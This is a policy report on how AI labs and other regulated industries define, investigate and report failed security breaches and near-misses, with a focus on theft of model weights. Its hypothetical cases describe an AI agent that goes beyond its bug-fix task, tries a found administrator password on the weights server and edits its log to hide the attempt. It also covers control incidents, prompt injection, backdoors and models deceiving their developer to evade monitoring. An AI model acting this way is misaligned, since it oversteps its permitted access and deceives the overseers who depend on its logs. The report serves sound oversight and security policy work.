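# Reporting and investigating failed security breaches at AI labs

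## What a security near-miss at an AI lab is

A security near-miss is an attempted or possible breach that someone or something stopped, or that failed by luck, before it caused loss or harm. The idea comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen in places such as aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026) apply it to computer security in *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, arguing that an organisation can learn about its weak points from a near-miss with less harm than from a real loss.

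At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the loss in question is often the theft of model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief pays only to run the model and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer cannot get the copy back, so it is important to study its defences after failed attempts rather than wait for a successful theft.

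### One stolen password, barrier by barrier

Suppose an outsider sends an engineer at a lab a link to a fake login page. She types in her password, and the outsider enters it at the lab's real login page. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an *event* as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and gives a login attempt as one example. So far the lab has only an event, recorded in its logs as a login with the engineer's name and the right password.

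The login page then requires a code from the engineer's phone. The outsider doesn't have the code, so the login fails. This is now an *attempted compromise*, an act meant to get past a security control, whether or not it succeeds. It is also a near-miss. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a law on cybersecurity in important companies and public bodies, counts an event as a near miss if it could have damaged the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of data or services, but was prevented or "did not materialise". The same law defines an *incident* as an event that does compromise one of those four properties.

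Attempted compromises and near-misses overlap, but they are not the same. If a lab leaves a folder of weights open to the internet for a weekend and nobody finds it, that is a near-miss without an attempt. A successful theft involves an attempt but is not a near-miss. A rule that covers only "attempts" would not cover the open folder, which may be more alarming than a failed attempt.

One more barrier fails if the engineer, expecting some kind of prompt, reads the code out to a caller who claims to be from the help desk. The outsider can then get into her account and read her mail, so the lab has an incident. The weights may still be safe. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to read the full weights, so a lab can put them behind interfaces that resist copying; the files also run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to notice. An outsider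 who reaches the mail but not the weights has caused an incident for the mail and a near-miss for the weights.

Real cases can be mixed in this way too. In 2016, thieves tried to take nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh Bank with fraudulent payment messages, until an employee at Deutsche Bank queried the spelling "fandation" in one of them. Van Steen and colleagues class this as a near-miss because the query prevented further losses of around $850–870 million, although the thieves had already stolen some money.

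Applied to the stolen password, the available definitions come out roughly like this:

| How far the outsider gets | European Union | Nelson and colleagues | Van Steen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong password, login page refuses | Near-miss at most | Event; possibly an incident, after analysis | Probably not a near-miss, since no barrier failed |
| Right password, phone check refuses | Near-miss | Probably an incident | Near-miss, if few barriers remained |
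| Reads the engineer's mail, cannot reach the weights | Incident | Incident | Near-miss as regards the weights |
| Copies the weights | Incident | Incident | Incident |

Nelson and colleagues take their broad definition of an incident from US statute. It covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority, and any violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law or security policy. An outsider who enters a stolen password but is stopped by the phone check seems to meet that definition. The same login attempt can therefore be a near-miss under European law and an incident under the American definition, so a rule to report all incidents will cover different events depending on which definition it uses.

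Van Steen and colleagues instead define a near-miss as an attack that gets past some defences before others stop it. An automatic block counts if the system that made it was the final or near-final barrier. This excludes most of the junk that a login page blocks every day, but a lab can't classify the stolen password without knowing which barriers lay behind the phone check. If five strong barriers remained, a strict reader could deny that this was a near-miss. The researchers concede that the field has not settled whether to define near-misses by technical signals, by the organisation's exposure or by the number of barriers breached.

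Van Steen and colleagues also count attacks that failed by luck. The engineer might have believed the fake email, meant to deal with it after a meeting, and forgotten. Or the outsider might have got in but failed because the malicious software was written for a newer version of a program than the lab was running. No person or system stopped the attack in either case. The researchers recommend that organisations start with cases where a person or system did intervene, since action is easier to monitor than its absence. That is a sensible place to begin, but it leaves out the cases where the defences did nothing, and the researchers themselves warn that relying on luck can hide a vulnerability.

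### Outsiders, staff and the lab's own agents

The outsider with the password is one example of a large class of attackers, from ordinary criminals to state intelligence services. RAND counted 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. One category is the compromise of existing credentials, according to the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*.

Staff are another source, and one that is harder to deal with because they need access to do their jobs. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including contractors, vendors and former staff. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Accidental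 insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an email address or clicking on a link in a fraudulent message, as the engineer did. Intentional insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, and some collude with outsiders.

Many near-misses thus have two sources. The stolen password involved a deliberate act by an outsider and an honest mistake by an employee, and a sensible response to one would not address the other. Some staff near-misses also leave no trace. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, these aren't contained in a single file, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. If an employee begins such a conversation but decides to stop before giving anything away, no log will show it, and the lab will know only if the employee mentions it.

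The newest source is the lab's own AI agents, meaning models that software equips with tools so that they can carry out tasks by themselves. The standard definitions here come from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document of October 2026 in which the standards agency and the cybersecurity agency joined the National Security Agency. (It speaks of "SI agents" because US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI, under an order that, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, covers the same technologies as before.)

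In that document, a *control incident* is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers explicit and implicit measures that set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the lab. A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

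An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The three agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, in which a stranger hides orders in a web page that the agent reads, or from a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model to make it misbehave on a cue. Neither prompt injection nor a backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

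In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves physical machinery or writes to outsiders may have caused a control incident without breaking into anything.

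Suppose an agent assigned to fix a bug on a test machine finds an administrator's password in a file and tries it on the server that holds the weights, and the server rejects it. This would clearly be a near-miss if a human outsider had done it, but the agent's case is less clear because the definition covers breaches of policy, including implicit policy, and the agent has already gone outside its task. Read literally, the definition could make the failed attempt a control incident, provided that it was "significant". A control near-miss would then be something earlier, such as a monitor ending the run as soon as the agent's plan mentions the password, or an engineer discovering that the test machine had an open route to the weights that no agent had yet used. The classification depends largely on what counts as "significant", and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for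 future work.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot that leaves out attacks which companies using agents have to worry about. In the agencies' defense, a hijacked agent can still cause a cybersecurity incident under the older definition, and the fix is different because the lab has to keep an attacker's text away from the agent rather than deal with the agent's own conduct. The exclusion still creates a practical difficulty for the people on duty, though it seems too small to settle in a definition. When they see an agent try a password, they don't yet know whether a planted instruction lay behind it, and somebody has to read through what the agent saw and did. A lab therefore can't require that an agent acted uninstructed before it opens an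 inquiry, since the inquiry is how it finds out.

These definitions may change because NIST plans to revise its general guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In the meantime, although the wording is voluntary, the two control definitions will probably shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, according to a legal commentary in the National Law Review.

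### Four decisions about one event

After the refused login, the lab has to decide whether to record it, whether to investigate it formally, whether to tell anyone outside, and whether to discipline the engineer. A single ranking of events by seriousness is a poor basis for all four decisions, because they have different downsides and serve different people.

Recording takes very little effort, since software does most of it, and the records are often useful only in large numbers. One refused login with a correct password may mean little, but thirty in a week mean that somebody has a list of passwords. A lab can't recover details it didn't record at the time, which is a reason to set a low bar for what it records.

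A formal investigation takes people away from other work to pull the logs, talk to the engineer, establish why the attack got as far as it did and write up the result. The *investigation threshold* is the test an event must meet before a lab opens such an investigation. The test includes how much harm the event could have done and how well the lab understands it. A minor event that nobody can explain may deserve more effort than a frightening one with a known cause. NIST, NSA and CISA advise labs to establish criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses before anything goes wrong.

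The *reporting threshold* is the test for whether a lab must tell someone outside the organisation about an event. Much of the benefit of reporting goes to others, such as a second lab that the same attackers will try next. The reporting lab bears the legal risk and embarrassment, and gives a description of its defences to people it doesn't control. An event can meet this threshold without meeting the investigation threshold, or the reverse. A lock fault specific to one building may call for a thorough investigation but no outside report. If attackers target AI engineers with a new kind of fake login page, the lab may need to warn other labs the same afternoon, before any investigation.

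Discipline depends on what a person knew and did. The engineer made the same mistake whether the phone check stopped the attack or the weights were stolen. If the outcome decided her punishment, it would depend on how well the lab's other barriers worked. A researcher who tries to steal the weights and fails at the first barrier has caused a very small technical event, but the lab would still have every reason to act against him.

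Of the four decisions, people disagree most about outside reporting. One position, modelled on electricity grid rules, is that labs should have to report certain failed attempts as well as successful breaches. Another, which current AI law largely follows, is that they should have to report only serious incidents. A third, borrowed from aviation, is that labs and their staff should report near-misses confidentially and be protected from penalties for what they disclose.

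## The case for requiring reports of failed attempts

Before 2021, American utilities had to report a cyberattack only if it had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", the jobs that keep the electricity grid running. They reported no such attacks in 2015 or 2016.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, suspected that the rule was too narrow. Its *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), better known as Order 848, compared the empty record with two other counts from 2016. Utilities reported four cyber incidents to the Department of Energy that year, two suspected attacks and two actual ones, and a Department of Homeland Security response team handled 59 incidents in the energy sector. The 59 include incidents at oil and gas companies, so the comparison is loose, but even the four reported by utilities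 were missing from the grid's own record.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which was responsible for the rule, agreed with FERC about the gap. NERC writes mandatory standards for the grid and submits them to FERC for approval. In 2017, it had warned that a year without reportable incidents didn't mean the risk was low, and recommended counting "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious".

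FERC's reasoning depends on how utilities protect their control systems. Each utility sets up an *electronic security perimeter* around the network that its important control systems use, and controls access with firewalls, login servers and intrusion alarms. An attacker who takes over the firewall can enter the network more easily and may gain control of the equipment behind it. Under the old rule, as FERC read it, a utility did not have to report that an attacker had taken over its firewall unless the attack disrupted reliability tasks, so other utilities with the same firewall would not hear about the attack until it succeeded somewhere.

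This argument seems even stronger for a frontier developer, since a utility can usually restore power after an outage but a lab can't get copied weights back.

FERC also argued that reporting attempts would add little burden. Another grid standard already required utilities to log successful logins, failed logins and failed access attempts, so the new duty was to pass on some of what they had already recorded. The argument is only partly convincing, because software can log a failed login automatically, but a person has to decide whether it was an attack.

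### Why FERC made reporting compulsory

Many utilities accepted the aim but objected to a mandatory rule. The Edison Electric Institute and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, two industry groups, told FERC that utilities and government already shared information about threats voluntarily. They feared that a mandatory rule would overlap with this work and shift attention from security to compliance. Idaho Power similarly said that writing reports would leave staff less time to monitor and defend their systems. Arizona Public Service thought that utilities could simply send copies of their Department of Energy forms to the other agencies.

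FERC replied that nobody had given a compelling explanation of why a broader duty would displace voluntary sharing. Voluntary reports could add context to the baseline information that every utility had to supply. One commenter, Appelbaum, warned of a "degraded threat image" without mandatory reporting. Relying on volunteers is a problem when, as with labs, much of the benefit of a report goes to others.

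NERC supported broader reporting but wanted to collect the information through a standing data request, which it could change more easily than a formal standard. FERC chose a standard so that it could review and approve the text, audit utilities and enforce the reporting requirement. It expected little need for flexibility because it had defined the protected equipment by functions such as authentication and alerting rather than by particular technologies. NERC could still use data requests to collect any additional information.

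A more difficult objection concerned the word "attempt". EnergySec, an energy-industry security organisation, told FERC that most failed logins are benign and that there were orders of magnitude too many for mandatory reporting. It also thought that judging whether someone had attempted a compromise would be highly subjective. The energy company NRG asked for a definition that required something more serious than a port scan, in which a stranger's computer checks which of a network's entry points are open. The group Resilient Societies, by contrast, worried that the proposal was too narrow and might not cover malware that had infected a system without disrupting anything.

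FERC replied to Resilient Societies that such an infection would count as an attempted compromise. It left the general threshold to NERC's drafting process, where technical experts could consider which systems to include and what level of attempt should be reported. That division of labour was reasonable, but it meant FERC had ordered utilities to report attempts before the term was defined.

### How the grid standard works

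NERC responded with a standard called CIP-008-6, which took effect in the United States on 1 January 2021. Its two main definitions have confusing names.

A *Cyber Security Incident* is a malicious act or suspicious event that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, a grid control system, or that compromises, or attempts to compromise, a perimeter or the systems that control and monitor access to it. Perimeters and access systems count only if they protect control systems with a high or medium impact on the grid.

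A *Reportable Cyber Security Incident* requires an actual compromise or disruption of a control system that performs a reliability task, or of the electronic perimeter or access systems around high- and medium-impact equipment. Compromising a control system can meet this definition even if the system still operates, as FERC noted when it approved the standard in 2019. The new definition is therefore broader than the old one, even without counting attempts. Utilities must also report attempts to compromise the covered systems, even though these fall under the first definition rather than this one.

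Suppose the outsider from the earlier example tries a stolen password on a utility's remote-access server. The server accepts the password but refuses the login because he doesn't have the code from the employee's phone. The utility's staff find the failed login in their records and compare it with the utility's written criteria for what counts as an attempt. CIP-008-6 requires every covered utility to have such criteria but doesn't supply them.

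If the staff decide that the login was an attempt to compromise the server, the utility has until the end of the next calendar day to send a first notice. It must give three facts, as far as it knows them:

- the functional impact that the attacker achieved or tried to achieve (here, perhaps access to the control network);
- the attack vector, meaning the way in (a stolen password);
- the level of intrusion achieved or attempted (the server accepted the password but not the login).

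The notice goes to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC operates to warn the industry about threats. FERC receives an annual public summary from NERC that leaves out the utilities' names, but not the individual reports. If the staff later discover that the password came from a fake login page, they have seven days from that discovery to send an update.

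If the outsider had taken control of the server, the utility would have had one hour to give notice. Some utilities said this was too short, especially since they had to notify two recipients. In NERC's *Project 2018-02 Modifications to CIP-008 Cyber Security Incident Reporting* (2019), the drafters replied that a phone call or an email with preliminary information would be enough, and that the standard set no deadline for a full report. Other utilities wanted an exemption for emergencies. The drafters refused, arguing that other utilities most need a warning during an emergency.

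Each of these deadlines starts when the utility makes its decision, not when the attack happens or is first noticed, because the drafters wanted to avoid rushing investigations. But a utility that takes three weeks to decide that a login was an attempt can still meet the next-day deadline, and by then the attacker may have tried the password trick on many others.

### Who decides what an attempt is

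The drafters knew that utilities wanted a clearer definition. NERC's *Comment Report* (2018) collects comments on the first draft from about 116 companies. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District predicted that companies would apply the definition inconsistently because it didn't say what made something an "attempt" or "suspicious". Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, called the phrase "attempt to compromise or disrupt" very broad and asked for a detailed description.

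The power company Luminant gave the example of a utility that scans a portable device before connecting it to the control network and finds malware. All malware is an attempt to compromise something, Luminant pointed out, but most of it isn't aimed at power operations. Another example was extensive scanning from outside, which is often the first step of a real attack, but inexperienced people also do it without a particular target. Luminant suggested that utilities report such minor events together at regular intervals and individually report only those with clear signs of an intent to disrupt the grid. This would have preserved the information without requiring staff to settle each borderline case within a day.

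The drafters let each utility write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. NERC argued that no two utilities are alike, and that an attempt can only be recognised by comparison with what is normal in a particular organisation. It also argued that fixed criteria would go out of date as attacks and defences changed, and might take discretion away from the experts who knew the systems. NERC offered examples in separate guidance. According to the consultancy TRC Companies, one example defined an attempt as an act with malicious intent to gain access to a device or harm its normal operation.

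These are good reasons for some flexibility. A hundred failed logins may be routine at a company with thousands of remote workers and very alarming on a control network that six people use. But these reasons don't rule out a minimum. The drafters could have required every utility to report, for example, any outsider who used a valid password, and left the rest to local judgement. A test of malicious intent is especially hard to apply, because a utility can't tell from a failed login why someone typed the password.

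One commenter liked the flexibility but expected FERC to revisit the issue, since every utility would define an attempt differently. NERC replied that it had tried to balance flexibility and consistency.

### Seventeen reports in five years

Utilities filed two reports under the new standard in 2021, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). None of these sixteen described a Reportable Cyber Security Incident. In 2025 they filed one report, the fewest in any year on record (RTO Insider, *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025*, 2026). More companies helped comment on the standard's first draft than have since filed reports.

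One of the three reports made to the E-ISAC in 2024 came from a utility that had received 20 alerts about failed logins to a server in front of a medium-impact control system. The attempts came from addresses in Wyoming and Florida but used the same username, so the utility concluded that a single attacker was probably responsible.

A second utility reported two waves of failed logins to its remote-access service about a month apart. The attackers didn't get in, but the second wave locked about 20 users out of their accounts and strained the IT help desk. NERC thought the first wave may have been a precursor to the second. In the third case, someone at a foreign address scanned a utility's control network and made initial connections before the firewall blocked the traffic.

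None of these attempts affected the grid, so the old rule probably wouldn't have required reports of any of them. The reports contain details that another utility could use, such as the pairing of distant addresses with one username. To that extent, the new standard does what FERC intended.

But sixteen reports are very few to learn from. About 38 percent of them, six reports over four years, involved malware, and NERC said it hadn't established any trends in how attackers try to get in. It's also hard to believe that only one or two utilities had a burst of failed logins worth reporting in all of 2024, given EnergySec's claim about how common failed logins are. Other utilities probably saw similar events and decided they didn't count.

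NERC became suspicious early on, and in the third quarter of 2021 it began to study how utilities applied the standard by reviewing past audits and sending a questionnaire to about 30 companies. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found no material change in the number of reported incidents and attempts since the standard took effect. Most utilities had advanced detection tools and staff trained to use them. But the standard allowed subjective criteria for what counted as an attempt, and most utilities' procedures also left some discretion to staff. If detection was good, the criteria are the likely reason that reports were still rare.

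People involved in the revision have described how this can happen. In NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting*, T. Hall warned the team that people might be shifting the definition to whatever suited their circumstances best. NERC's notes of a later team meeting (2025) record that utilities weren't classing some events as compromises because the events hadn't affected the grid. This was a mistake, since FERC had ordered the new standard to get away from a test of impact. These are remarks rather than measurements, but they come from people working on the problem and are consistent with the low numbers.

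Another possible explanation is that outsiders may rarely get close enough to attempt anything. One group of commenters pointed out, in responses that NERC (2022) collected, that many of the protected systems don't face the internet. In the same document, Minnkota Power Cooperative objected that NERC hadn't justified a minimum threshold just by showing that utilities used discretion. Minnkota had a point, because NERC's summary doesn't count the attempts that utilities detected but chose not to report, and without that count nobody can tell how many reports are missing.

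Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring The Truth* makes a stronger accusation. It contrasts the eight reports in one of NERC's annual summaries with 35 cases in which control centres told the Department of Energy that they had completely lost monitoring or control for at least 30 minutes. But software faults and failed communications lines can also cause such losses, so the 35 cases are evidence that utilities failed to report attempts only if some of them were attacks.

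Letting each utility write its own criteria probably led to under-reporting, although the size of the effect is unknown. The flood of reports that some utilities feared never came, but FERC also didn't get the fuller picture of threats it wanted. This is evidence against the way NERC wrote the reporting requirement more than against the requirement itself.

### Attempts to fix the threshold

NERC's study recommended a minimum expectation for what counts as an attempt, without requiring utilities to report every port scan, fraudulent email or file that antivirus software flags. The resulting project began in 2022. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023), the team wrote that missing reports make it harder for utilities to learn from each other's mistakes, deal with complex malware and notice when someone is attacking several of them at once. Detecting a coordinated campaign requires reports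 from many companies, because each victim may see only one odd login.

The team's own members had trouble agreeing on cases. In NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting threshold SAR Drafting Team Meeting*, one participant described a fraudulent email that a utility caught before it did harm. The email targeted a particular person and contained a malicious link that was highly relevant or novel. When he asked how many people would call this an attempt to compromise, a few said yes, partly because the aim was to get such information shared. Another participant worried that a broader rule would produce too many reports. Labs also face the problem of how many reports a threshold produces, since their staff receive a steady stream of fraudulent email too.

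A participant named L. Good proposed a more concrete test, recorded in NERC's notes of the 27 May 2025 meeting. An attempt would include any action that "circumvents, disables, or renders ineffective" one or more required security controls, whatever its practical effect on the grid. Staff can check this because they need to know only whether a control failed, and don't have to guess at the attacker's intentions or at what might have happened next.

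Under Good's test, the stolen password would probably count because the outsider got past the password check, even though the phone check stopped him. A thousand wrong passwords wouldn't count. The three events that utilities reported in 2024 might not count either, since the controls seem to have held each time. A clear threshold can therefore exclude some events that a vague one would cover. Regulators who also want to hear about large campaigns that fail at the first barrier need another kind of report, such as Luminant's periodic summaries.

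The revision has been slow, so more than five years after the duty to report attempts took effect, utilities still decide for themselves what an attempt is. A first ballot on the new threshold was extended to 23 September 2026, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*. A different revision of the same standard, CIP-008-7.1, becomes enforceable on 1 July 2028, but it is part of a set of changes about virtualisation (using software to run many separate machines on shared hardware). Utilities may adopt that set early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026).

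This delay is a reason to put a minimum definition in the first version of any rule for AI labs. The definition could name a few events that every lab must report, such as an outsider having a valid password or an unauthorised attempt to read the model weights from inside the network, and let labs add their own criteria.

### Nuclear plants: attacks that could have caused harm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a different approach in 10 CFR 73.77, a rule on cyberattacks that it adopted in 2015. Operators of nuclear power plants must report an attack that caused harm, but also one that could have done so. The deadline depends on the kind of event:

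| Deadline | What the operator must report or record |
|---|---|
| One hour | A cyberattack that harmed a safety, security or emergency-preparedness function |
| Four hours | An attack that could have harmed one of these functions; a suspected or actual attack by someone with access to the protected systems |
| Eight hours | Behaviour or statements that may indicate intelligence-gathering or planning for a cyberattack |
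| 24 hours | Weaknesses and failures in the plant's cybersecurity programme, which go into its own records rather than to the NRC |

The deadlines for reports to the NRC run from discovery or from the receipt of information, so an operator can't postpone them by taking a long time to classify the event. For an attack that did or could have done harm, and for an attack by an insider, the operator must also send a written report within 60 days. (There is one more four-hour duty, for cases in which the operator has told another government agency about a cybersecurity event that it doesn't otherwise have to report.)

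Applying "could have caused" still requires judgement. Almost any attack could have caused harm if enough other defences had also failed, and an operator who trusts the remaining defences may conclude that a particular attack couldn't have. But the question is narrower than the one utilities face, because it covers a defined set of functions and depends on consequences rather than intent. A lab could similarly ask whether an attack could have exposed its weights.

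The separate treatment of insiders is also useful. An employee who tries to get at a protected system has already passed many of the barriers that would stop a stranger, so the NRC wants suspected insider attacks reported without waiting for proof of their potential effect. The 24-hour record also covers weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Under a similar duty, a lab that left a folder of weights open for a weekend would have to record the lapse even if nobody had exploited it.

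In 2023, the NRC adopted a physical security rule, 10 CFR 73.1200, that requires operators to report attempted theft of nuclear material and attempted sabotage as well as successful acts. The shortest deadline is 15 minutes, for an actual or imminent hostile action against a plant. If operators reported only successful thefts, the NRC might not learn about a group that failed at one plant until it had succeeded at another.

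These tiers may change because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including the security rules for reactors, to reduce unnecessary burdens.

### Defence contractors: approaches to staff

Grid and nuclear rules deal mainly with attacks on equipment and sites, while the rules for cleared contractors, American companies permitted to handle classified information, also cover approaches to employees. Under 32 CFR 117.8, these companies must report efforts by anyone, of any nationality, to gain illegal or unauthorised access to classified information or to compromise a cleared employee. They must also report contacts between cleared employees and known or suspected foreign intelligence officers.

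None of this depends on whether the other person obtained anything. Suppose that a stranger at a conference offers an engineer a generous consulting fee and then asks about a classified radar. She refuses and walks away. There has been no loss and no breach of the rules on her part, but her employer still has to report the contact. (The same section also deals with culpability reports, which concern a named person's fault and serve a different purpose.)

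Most of the defence industry sends these reports to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Its staff look for patterns across companies, pass leads to law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and publish unclassified assessments of which technologies foreign collectors are after and what methods they use. An engineer may think she met an unusually curious businessman, but if staff at four other companies report the same conversation with him, the agency is much better placed than any of the companies to recognise what he was doing.

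A duty to report suspicious contacts could help AI labs protect the know-how that, as RAND pointed out, an employee can give away in conversation. A rule modelled on the grid standard would cover attempts on the lab's systems but not a fake recruiter who asks a researcher how her team trained its latest model. The duty to report contacts would cover the recruiter's approach, as long as she recognises it and is willing to report it. She may be reluctant to do so if she answered his first few questions before she became suspicious.

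## The case for requiring reports of serious incidents only

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks that the law should require reports only of events that meet a precise definition of an incident, and that near-misses generally belong in voluntary channels. Its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share safety information about their models, including threats. A member lab that stops an outsider with a stolen password can therefore already warn the others voluntarily.

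The reasoning for requiring reports of serious incidents only appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which separates three activities that people often confuse. *Information sharing* is continuous and runs in many directions, as when one lab tells the others about a new kind of fake login page. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it usually runs one way. *Incident response* means containing the event and recovering from it, such as by resetting the engineer's password and closing any session the outsider opened.

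The Forum worries that a rule that treats these as one activity will serve all of them badly. If the definition of a reportable event is too broad, the authority will receive too many reports to easily find the ones that need action. If the definition is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum also warns against sharing arrangements that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". If a lab has to file a formal report whenever it tells competitors about a near-miss, it has a good reason to tell them less.

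The Forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if the form assumes that the lab has already found the root cause. A reporting duty doesn't give authorities the staff to act on the reports they receive, so the Forum wants governments to build that capacity at the same time as they create the duty.

Electric utilities' experience with CIP-008-6 supports the warning about vague definitions but not the fear of too many reports. However, utilities might have filed far more reports under a stricter definition of an attempt.

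Mandates could plausibly discourage sharing, but the Forum doesn't give a case in which this happened. The Forum also has an interest in the outcome, because its members would have to write the reports. It recommends that companies required to report help define what they must report. Regulators need these companies' expertise, but if the labs want the public to rely on voluntary sharing instead of a legal duty, it matters how well the sharing works.

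### What the labs agreed to share

The March 2025 agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from).
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
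- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

A failed theft of weights is easy to classify as a threat, but a folder of weights that a lab leaves open for a weekend is harder to classify. It might count as a weakness, but the lab would have little reason to tell its competitors about an embarrassing mistake that gives them no information about who is attacking them.

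The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. They may use it to detect threats, prepare for incidents, test models, improve safeguards, do safety research and fix weaknesses in their own systems. They may use it in model development only to make models safer, for example by generating training data that addresses a known safety gap. These limits matter because the members are competitors, and an account of an attack can reveal a lot about the victim's systems.

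Competitors that share information may also violate antitrust law. The Forum says it designed the agreement to comply, but some companies would like more certainty. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published endorsements of the CATS Act, including one from Google's head of government affairs. The bipartisan bill would give AI companies antitrust protection when they share information about threats. This would remove one obstacle to voluntary sharing, but the bill would not require companies to share.

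The Forum says the first year's results are promising and have led to concrete security improvements at member firms. It gives no figures for how much the labs shared or how many of the items were near-misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs admit their own mistakes to one another or mostly exchange jailbreaks that affect everyone.

The arrangement also leaves out the government and developers outside the Forum, though the Forum hopes to bring in more companies and is exploring ways to share with governments. In April 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to AI companies to ask about their policy for notifying the government if they suspected that a foreign actor had accessed their weights (Office of Senator Jim Banks). In a May letter, he asked which incidents the law should require them to report (Office of Senator Jim Banks).

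### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Three American states have answered that question with a very high threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident*. The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It has four kinds:

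1. Somebody accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
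4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena say the existing laws require little more in a report than a date and a brief summary.

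Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a lab's weights and quietly runs the model in its own data centre. The first kind of incident covers this only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The billion-dollar figure probably doesn't cover it either, even if the model cost more than that to train, because it concerns the damage a model does rather than the value of a stolen model. So the lab could have no duty under these laws to tell anyone about the theft. If the thieves used the model to hurt people a year later, the lab might never learn that its model was involved.

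A failed theft is even further from meeting the definition, because if the phone check stops the outsider, nobody accesses the weights and nobody is injured.

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it can apply to a failed attempt by the lab's own model. Suppose the agent from the earlier example tries an administrator's password on the server that holds the weights, is rejected, and then edits its log to hide the attempt. The lab might still have to report the event if the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state laws can therefore cover a failed theft by an AI agent but not the same failed theft by a foreign government, which is a strange result if their purpose is to protect the weights.

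### The European rules

The European Union also defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, but its rules go further on theft. Under the AI Act (2024), a *serious incident* is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

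The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines. A developer that has signed the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The five-day category includes the copying of weights out of the lab, whether by a person or by the model itself, so a theft seems to require a report even if it injures nobody.

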